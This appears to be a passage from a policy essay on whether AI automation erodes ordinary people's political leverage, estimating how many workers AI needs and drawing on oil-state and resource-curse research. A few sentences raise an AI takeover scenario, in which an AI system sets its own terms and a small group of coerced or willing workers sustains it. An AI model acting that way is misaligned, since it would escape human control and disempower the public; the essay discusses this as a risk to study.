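Factories buy far more ordinary robots than humanoids. They installed over 600,000 ordinary robots in 2025 and now have 5 million in operation, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Lee expects specialised machines to keep their advantage over humanoids because they are cheaper, tougher and easier to repair. A robot bolted to the floor can do most of a job if somebody brings it parts and fixes it when it breaks. Companies would then automate 95 to 99 per cent of the work, hire people for the rest, and expand on that basis.

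That would leave many people in work, but perhaps not enough to give the public much leverage. Cotra therefore proposes tracking how many people it takes to sustain the AI population, a weaker milestone than self-sufficiency. Her guess for today is tens of millions, and Lee agreed, but nobody has counted them. She wants researchers to go through the production chain, record which steps people still perform, and work out how many people could disappear without affecting the AI systems.

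A simple formula shows how much depends on the last few tasks. Let N₀ be the number of people needed today, a the share of their work that machines take over, and g the size of the AI industry compared with today. The number needed later is

N = N₀ × (1 − a) × g.

Taking N₀ as 20 million gives the following.

| Share of the work automated | People needed if the industry stays the same size | People needed if it grows tenfold |
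|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000,000 | 20,000,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Raising the share of work that is automated from 99 to 99.99 per cent removes 99 of every 100 people still needed. Progress through this late stage proved very hard to predict for self-driving cars. Growth increases the need for people, so an industry that automated nine-tenths of its work while growing tenfold would need as many people as before.

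Lee doubts that the number of workers needed could fall to thousands before robots can do everything. He thinks it would be at least in the millions, because the remaining tasks are scattered around the world, from mines and forests to telephone poles and crawl spaces, and a worker in one place can't cover for another far away. If AI needs copper from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there when the machine jams. Geography does set a minimum, but an operator with enough warning could manage with fewer people for some time by stockpiling materials, closing remote sites or flying in repair crews.

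The number of workers needed matters because an operator can pay or frighten a few thousand people far more easily than a few million. Paying 5,000 workers a million dollars a year each would cost $5 billion, which a large technology company could afford. Paying 20 million workers the same would cost $20 trillion, around two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year. An operator could also house a few thousand workers and their families in guarded towns, where they would be easier to threaten, but 20 million workers would have friends and relatives in every city, so an operator who mistreated them would face much of the public as well.

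So an operator could depend completely on human labour and still ignore nearly everyone, just as Hume's emperor needed only his guards. An AI system that set its own terms could do the same. Cotra especially worries that once the number of workers needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough to sustain an AI takeover.

The few essential workers might be very powerful. If only 3,000 chip engineers could keep the plants running, they could demand almost anything, and they might use their position to protect everyone else. But they would have to agree among themselves, and the operator could offer them wealth and safety in return for loyalty. Their interests would also come to differ from those of people whose labor was no longer needed.

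The power of the workers AI still needed would depend on how hard they were to replace, as well as on how few of them there were. Cotra and Lee discussed a society in which AI directs unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before AI is fully self-sufficient, though he believes it would take tens of millions of workers rather than a thousand, and he hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Some warehouse workers already take instructions from software, so his hope may be too optimistic. AI would need many workers in such a society but could replace any one of them, so they would have leverage only if most of them refused together.

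### Who can refuse something now

At present, several groups could withhold something the AI industry needs. Their leverage depends on whether they could interrupt AI services that people already use or only slow the industry's growth. The timings below are rough.

| Group | What it could withhold | Effect on AI services already running |
|---|---|---|
| Power station and grid workers | Electricity | Outages within hours or days, unless a site has its own supply |
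| Data centre technicians | Repairs | More and more failures over weeks and months |
| Chip plant workers | New chips | Little at first, then shortages as old chips wear out |
| Makers of turbines and transformers | Equipment for new power supplies | Little, apart from a lack of spare parts |
| Communities | Land and permits for new sites | None |

Power workers could act fastest, but unless they could isolate the data centres, they would also cut off hospitals and homes. Many would be unwilling to do that, for the same reasons they wouldn't black out a city on their employer's orders.

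The people who make power equipment have more selective leverage. Jacobin's *Workers Have a Secret Weapon Against the AI Build-Out* argues that AI's expansion relies on gas turbines and transformers from a handful of plants in the American South. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries supply more than 75 per cent of the world's gas turbines, and customers have booked turbines into 2030. GE Vernova's data centre sales reached $2.4 billion in one recent quarter, more than in the whole previous year. When every turbine already has a buyer, a strike delays somebody's data centre, which gives employers a strong reason to settle quickly.

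A turbine strike would slow the AI industry's growth without threatening the services it already provides, so it would do little to restrain an operator content with the AI systems it had. Scarcity also attracts investment, and every additional plant weakens the position of workers at existing ones. Siemens Energy is spending $1 billion to expand its production of grid equipment, and it will resume making turbines at a plant in Charlotte, North Carolina, that stopped in 2020. Workers who win a strike may also settle for higher wages, which would do nothing for people outside the industry.

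Chip plant workers may be able to hold out for longer, because a new plant doesn't come with people who know how to run it. But they would become easier to replace if their company recorded how its best technicians dealt with faults and trained an AI system on the recordings. The workers would have to bargain over those recordings before the system learned the job.

Communities can refuse a site before anyone builds on it. In the March 2026 poll that Holmes cites, Gallup (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans opposed a local AI data centre, including 63 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats, and only 7 per cent were strongly in favour. Opposition seems to be growing. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of American adults opposed new data centres in their area in June and July, up from 49 per cent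 about four months earlier. The two organisations' spring figures differ by 22 points, so the exact level probably depends on how the pollster asks, and Annenberg's rise is better evidence than either total.

Developers are still building data centres despite local opposition. American developers started $46.5 billion of data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 and had another $63.2 billion close to starting, according to ConstructConnect's *Gallup Survey Finds Local Opposition to Data Centers as U.S. Construction Surges* (2026). One reason is that opponents can stop a project only by winning in every community the developer considers. A project that fails in one state can move to another, or abroad. About a quarter of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby, and a poor county may accept one for the tax revenue.

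Holmes warns that governments could also take the decision away from local people, and the US government has already used powers of this kind for other industries. Since 1947, gas companies with a federal certificate have been able to take private land for pipelines over the owner's objections. A 1996 law prevents towns from rejecting a mobile phone mast over fears about its radio emissions if those emissions meet federal limits. In 2025 the Energy Department used emergency powers to keep a Michigan coal plant open past its planned closing date.

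Each of these powers has limits. Landowners can go to court and must receive compensation, and Congress would have to pass a new law before data centre developers could take land as pipeline companies do. Many legislators would hesitate to vote for such a law because opposition is this high in both parties. Residents therefore still have some leverage as voters, even where they could lose their say over a particular site. Their leverage is greatest before construction begins. Afterwards they can still contest an expansion or a new power line, but they have already given up the land.

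## Whether rulers who need people less give them less

Oil has already freed some governments from needing most of their citizens' work or taxes. Political scientists have spent decades studying whether those citizens have less say as a result, and several writers on AI base their forecasts on their findings. Since about 1980, oil seems to have helped dictatorships survive. There is much less evidence that it has harmed existing democracies.

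### From oil income to weak representation

Early twentieth-century economists used the term "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments elsewhere. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) credits the term's current meaning to Hussein Mahdavy, who applied it in 1970 to states that receive large payments from foreigners, as Iran did for its oil. *The Rentier State* (1987), a collection edited by Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani, developed the idea into a theory of politics. Beblawi added that the government must receive the money directly and that only a few people must produce it, while most people distribute or spend it. An oil exporter usually fits this description, but a country that depends on coffee exports doesn't, because thousands of farmers grow the crop and receive the income.

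English and French kings who wanted more revenue had to bargain with taxpayers, and many historians think parliaments gained their power that way. The theory's central claim is that a ruler with oil can leave people untaxed, so they have less reason to demand a say in government and no taxes to withhold if he refuses.

Kuwait's ruling family once relied on money from the merchants who ran pearling and trade. In 1938, leading merchants elected a council that briefly took over much of the government. Oil exports began in 1946, and the political scientist Jill Crystal found that oil made the rulers less accountable to the merchants.

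Kuwaiti citizens pay no income tax, the state provides free schooling and health care, and most citizens with jobs work for the government. They have elected a parliament since 1963, but their emirs have suspended it three times, most recently in May 2024. A government that doesn't need its people may therefore give them plenty of money but little say in government. Holmes fears this would happen in a country that lived on AI stipends.

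Oil revenue can also weaken opposition without any change in taxes. The government can use it to buy support with jobs and subsidies, pay for a larger security force, or prevent business associations and unions from becoming independent. Kiren Chaudhry argued that Middle Eastern governments set out to destroy independent organisations in the 1970s, but Ruth First found no consistent policy of that kind in Libya.

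John Waterbury, another specialist on the region, doubted the claim about taxes itself. He found that harsh taxation in the Middle East had often caused revolts but had not led to pressure for democracy. If he is right, a government's need for taxes gives people a reason to bargain, but they may also need a parliament or other body to bargain for them.

### What the statistics show

Ross tested the theory on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country every year from 0 (complete autocracy) to 10 (full democracy) and examined whether its oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population, and its membership in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. He estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did would lower a country's score by about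 1.5 points.

The loss was larger in poor countries. A country of 20 million people that found a field yielding $10 billion of oil exports a year would lose 0.93 points if its average income were $800, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000.

Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect to oil, but exports of food and other crops did not. Farming employs many people relative to the money it earns, so this result fits the idea that governments listen to people whose work they need. It fits equally well with the idea that governments listen to people whose taxes they need, since crop income goes mostly to farmers and the government has to tax them to get a share.

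Support for the tax mechanism was weaker. When Ross controlled for government revenue from personal and business taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17 per cent. Controlling for military spending reduced it by 6 per cent. Unless his measures were poor, most of the effect must have come about in other ways. He called these tests suggestive rather than conclusive.

A more basic problem is that oil states may differ from other countries in ways that his data don't capture. Causation could even run the other way. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from New York University's Development Research Institute, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who argue that conflict and poor institutions make countries dependent on resources. For example, factories may close in a badly governed country while the oil keeps flowing, which leaves the economy more dependent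 on oil.

Researchers can control for lasting differences between countries, such as colonial history, by comparing each country with its own past, a method called country fixed effects. In a footnote, Ross reported that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used this method. But the method has trouble detecting the effect of anything that hardly changes. Saudi Arabia was an oil state in every year of his data, so comparing it with its own past couldn't show what it would have been like without oil.

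In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dealt with this by collecting data from 1800 to 2006, which includes the years before most oil states produced any oil. They followed 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy tended to decline in only eight of them and to increase in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26. Their wider tests, on as many as 163 countries, also found no evidence that oil harmed democracy.

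In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that a country's own past is a poor guide when the rest of the world is changing too. The invented scores below, out of 100, show why.

| | Before oil income | After oil income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that finds oil | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Similar countries without oil | 40 | 65 | +25 |

The country that found oil gained 10 points while the others gained 25, which suggests that oil held it back by 15 points, as long as nothing else set it apart from the others during those years. Comparing the countries only afterwards could lead us to blame oil for the whole 25-point gap, 10 points of which existed before. Following only the country that found oil could lead us to conclude that oil helped, because that country gained 10 points.

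Something similar happened in the real data. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved further and faster.

This objection doesn't apply to Haber and Menaldo's wider tests, which included countries without oil. Andersen and Ross answered those differently, arguing that most of the years since 1800 provide little evidence about oil, because no country produced even $100 worth per person before 1918 and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies also took most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

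Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate, about 1.7 per cent a year. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate was 3.7 per cent a year for countries without much oil and 1.6 per cent for those with it. At these later rates, a dictatorship without much oil would have a 53 per cent chance of becoming a democracy within 20 years, and one with much oil would have a 27 per cent chance. Andersen and Ross also found that oil had a negative effect on democracy after about 1980 when they used Haber and Menaldo's own data and country fixed effects.

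Their estimates of the effect depend heavily on when they date the change. If they date it to 1980, about $2,600 more oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If they date it to 1984, the score falls by 4.7 points. They admit they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change, though the timing fits.

They also report that other studies found oil had no average effect on countries that were already democratic. So the best evidence concerns dictatorships that might have become democracies and didn't. We can learn much less from it about whether a democracy would decay if its government stopped needing workers and taxpayers.

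In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) counted hundreds of studies of the subject since 2001. He concluded in a review that oil makes authoritarian governments more durable, according to Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. Latin America seems to be an exception. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. He argues that oil can pay for public services without heavy taxes on the rich, who then have less to fear from elections.

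### Norway and Botswana

Fuel exports made up 13 per cent of Norway's economy in 1995, slightly more than their share of Iran's economy in 1983. But Norway had given all adults the vote by 1913, long before oil was found in Norway's part of the North Sea in 1969. When the oil money arrived, the country already had competing parties, independent courts, strong unions and an honest tax office.

Norwegians used these institutions to limit their government's dependence on oil. In 1990 parliament created a fund to hold the state's petroleum income, and governments now aim to spend only its expected return, about 3 per cent a year. Norwegians still pay high income taxes and a 25 per cent sales tax on most goods, so their government still needs working taxpayers. Norway shows that a democracy can choose to keep depending on its people, although its oil industry could not have replaced workers in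 the rest of the economy.

Botswana was far poorer and had been independent for only a year when geologists found diamonds there in 1967. By the mid-1990s, minerals made up a larger share of its economy than in any other country on Ross's list. Its chiefs had long held public assemblies where men could criticise them, and many scholars think this tradition helped the new state govern well.

Botswana has held regular elections ever since, but the same party won all of them until 2024, when it lost after a slump in diamond sales. That record fits both the view that early institutions protected democracy and rentier theory, since a party with diamond money to spend may find it easier to stay in office.

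### Whether workers can stop the supply

Oil also changed which workers could bring a country to a halt. In *Carbon Democracy* (2011), the political theorist Timothy Mitchell argues that workers in Europe and the United States won voting rights and welfare programmes partly because of how coal was mined and moved. Large numbers of miners dug it, often far from any supervisor, and trains carried it along a few main lines to factories, ports and power stations. Miners, railwaymen and dockers could cut off a country's energy within weeks by striking together, so governments had to take their demands seriously.

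Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and most of them worked above ground, where managers could watch them. Pumps and pipelines did much of the work that railwaymen had done. Tankers could change course at sea, so a company could respond to a strike in one country by sending oil from another. Mitchell argues that American officials encouraged Western Europe to switch to oil after the Second World War partly to weaken the coal unions.

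The historian Victor Seow gives a different account of coal in *Carbon Technocracy*, his study of Fushun in north-east China. Fushun was once the largest coal mine in Asia. Japanese managers ran it until 1945, and Chinese governments ran it afterwards. Its coal helped to power an empire and then a communist state, but neither gave the miners much say. Digging an essential fuel didn't bring them political power when the state could suppress their unions.

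Workers can lose this power even while the country still depends on the fuel they produce, as Britain's coal miners did. The miners won a large pay rise in 1972 after a strike that caused power cuts. During another dispute in 1974, the prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election and lost office. When the miners struck again in 1984, coal still produced most of Britain's electricity. But the government had stockpiled coal at power stations, the stations burned more oil, and many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working. The country could therefore hold out longer than the strikers, and the strike collapsed after a year.

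Oil workers have sometimes cut off oil supplies too. In late 1978, strikes in Iran's oil industry halted its exports and helped bring down the shah, who had spent much of the country's oil money on his armed forces. In Venezuela, much of the state oil company's staff went on strike in December 2002 to try to force President Hugo Chávez from office. Output collapsed, but Chávez kept the army's support, dismissed about 18,000 workers and restored most production within months.

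Essential workers can therefore restrain a ruler only if they can organise, hold out longer than his stockpiles and avoid being replaced. Running AI is more like oil than coal, because an operator with data centres in several countries can move much of its work between them in seconds. Making AI chips is closer to Mitchell's picture of coal, since most advanced chips come from a few plants, but a strike there would take much longer to affect existing services.

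### From oil to AI

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply the lesson of the oil states to AI that can do all work. They expect companies to stop hiring junior staff and then replace people at increasingly senior levels, a process they call pyramid replacement. In their view, states and companies that earn money from AI will lose their reason to care for ordinary people. They want developers to build AI that makes individuals more productive, so that powerful organisations still have a reason to bargain with them.

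The Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025) summarises the central claim as a loss of incentives to invest in people. The evidence from oil states only partly supports this. Ross found no sign that poor schooling or low life expectancy explained the lack of democracy there. He suggested that some of these governments may subsidise education and health care generously while using their money to reduce dissent. On that evidence, citizens would lose political influence before their government cut spending on schools, although it could make those cuts later with less risk.

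In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) notes that democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and became common only after industrialisation, so he asks whether it will last once the conditions that favoured it have gone. Like Holmes, he expects elites to have less reason to share power once automation makes labour less valuable.

Automation would also give the owners of the machines more to lose from democracy. People who earn wages may vote for moderate taxes on the rich, but people who earn nothing would need the owners to support them entirely. At the same time, the owners would have less reason to fear strikes. Garfinkel thinks dictatorship will more likely than not become the normal form of government again.

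His historical record also includes evidence against a simple link between being needed and having a say. Farming empires needed peasants for nearly all their food and taxes, and slave owners needed the people they enslaved, yet neither group could vote. The plague that struck Europe in 1347 made labour scarce across the continent. In England, wages rose and serfdom gradually disappeared, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tied peasants more tightly to the land. The shortage made workers more valuable, which also gave landlords a stronger motive to stop them from leaving.

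So rulers' need for people has never been enough to win those people a say, which weakens the idea that rulers grant rights only in exchange for labour. But it doesn't show that rights would survive if rulers stopped needing people. English peasants could use their scarcity to bargain because they could run away to another employer, and nobody would offer them better terms if no employer wanted workers.

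### Where AI differs from oil

Oil states earn their money by selling to foreigners, who can stop buying, but that leverage doesn't necessarily help a country's own people. The United Nations embargo of 1990 cut off most of Iraq's oil exports, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power until an invasion in 2003, and Iraqis gained no say in their government before then. The owner of an AI system might need outside customers less, since it could use the system for its own purposes, though today's AI companies depend heavily on sales.

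Oil can pay for police and soldiers but can't replace them. In February 1979, after months of protests and desertions, Iran's generals declared the armed forces neutral, and the monarchy fell. Bahrain's rulers have reduced this risk by recruiting many police officers abroad, and in 2011 they brought in troops and police from neighbouring states during mass protests. The forum post *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution* counts AI weapons and surveillance among the main threats to democracy. A ruler with reliable versions of both would need even foreign forces less, so the comparison with oil probably understates this danger.

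The wealthiest oil states still need a great deal of labour. In the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they cannot vote and generally need a job to stay. Rulers there have little need to reward citizens for their labour, because foreigners do most of it. AI could put people elsewhere in the same position as those citizens, but without a guaranteed income.

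The effect also depends on who receives the money. Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to hinder democracy when governments took the profits from private companies. Most AI income now goes to companies, so an AI-rich country would not automatically become a rentier state. It could become one if the government took over the companies or lived mainly on taxing them, and Norway's example suggests that such a government should limit its own use of the money. Leaving the income with the companies avoids that problem but gives their owners more wealth to influence politics. Dunning's reassuring finding from Latin America would also no longer apply, because any money for the public would have to come from the rich.

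Established democracies begin with advantages that most oil states lacked. *Why Democracies Survive*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, uses evidence from 1920 to 2019 to argue that wealth and party competition make democracies sturdier than they look. Even where leaders weakened democratic institutions, democracy survived more often than it broke down. Goldstein and Salib (2026) likewise argue in *Liberalism Forever* that people who fear permanent disempowerment underestimate the forces that have helped liberal societies avoid previously predicted crises. They defend markets and democracy as the best approach even after transformative AI.

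This record is a good reason to doubt that AI would quickly turn a rich democracy like Sweden into an autocracy like Saudi Arabia. It is weaker evidence about the longer run, because every democracy in it needed its people to work. Wealth may protect democracy because it produces educated citizens with skills that employers and governments want. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart, whose idea Ross drew on here, remarked that if wealth alone were enough, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. If AI made a country rich while its people's skills lost their value, that wealth might do little to protect its democracy.

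Rich democracies are still far from the position of an oil state. In 2024 the US federal government got about half its revenue from individual income taxes, a third from payroll taxes and only a tenth from corporate income tax. These figures overstate the government's reliance on workers, because much of the income tax comes from investments rather than wages. But a steep fall in the payroll tax share would be an early sign that the government was coming to need workers less.
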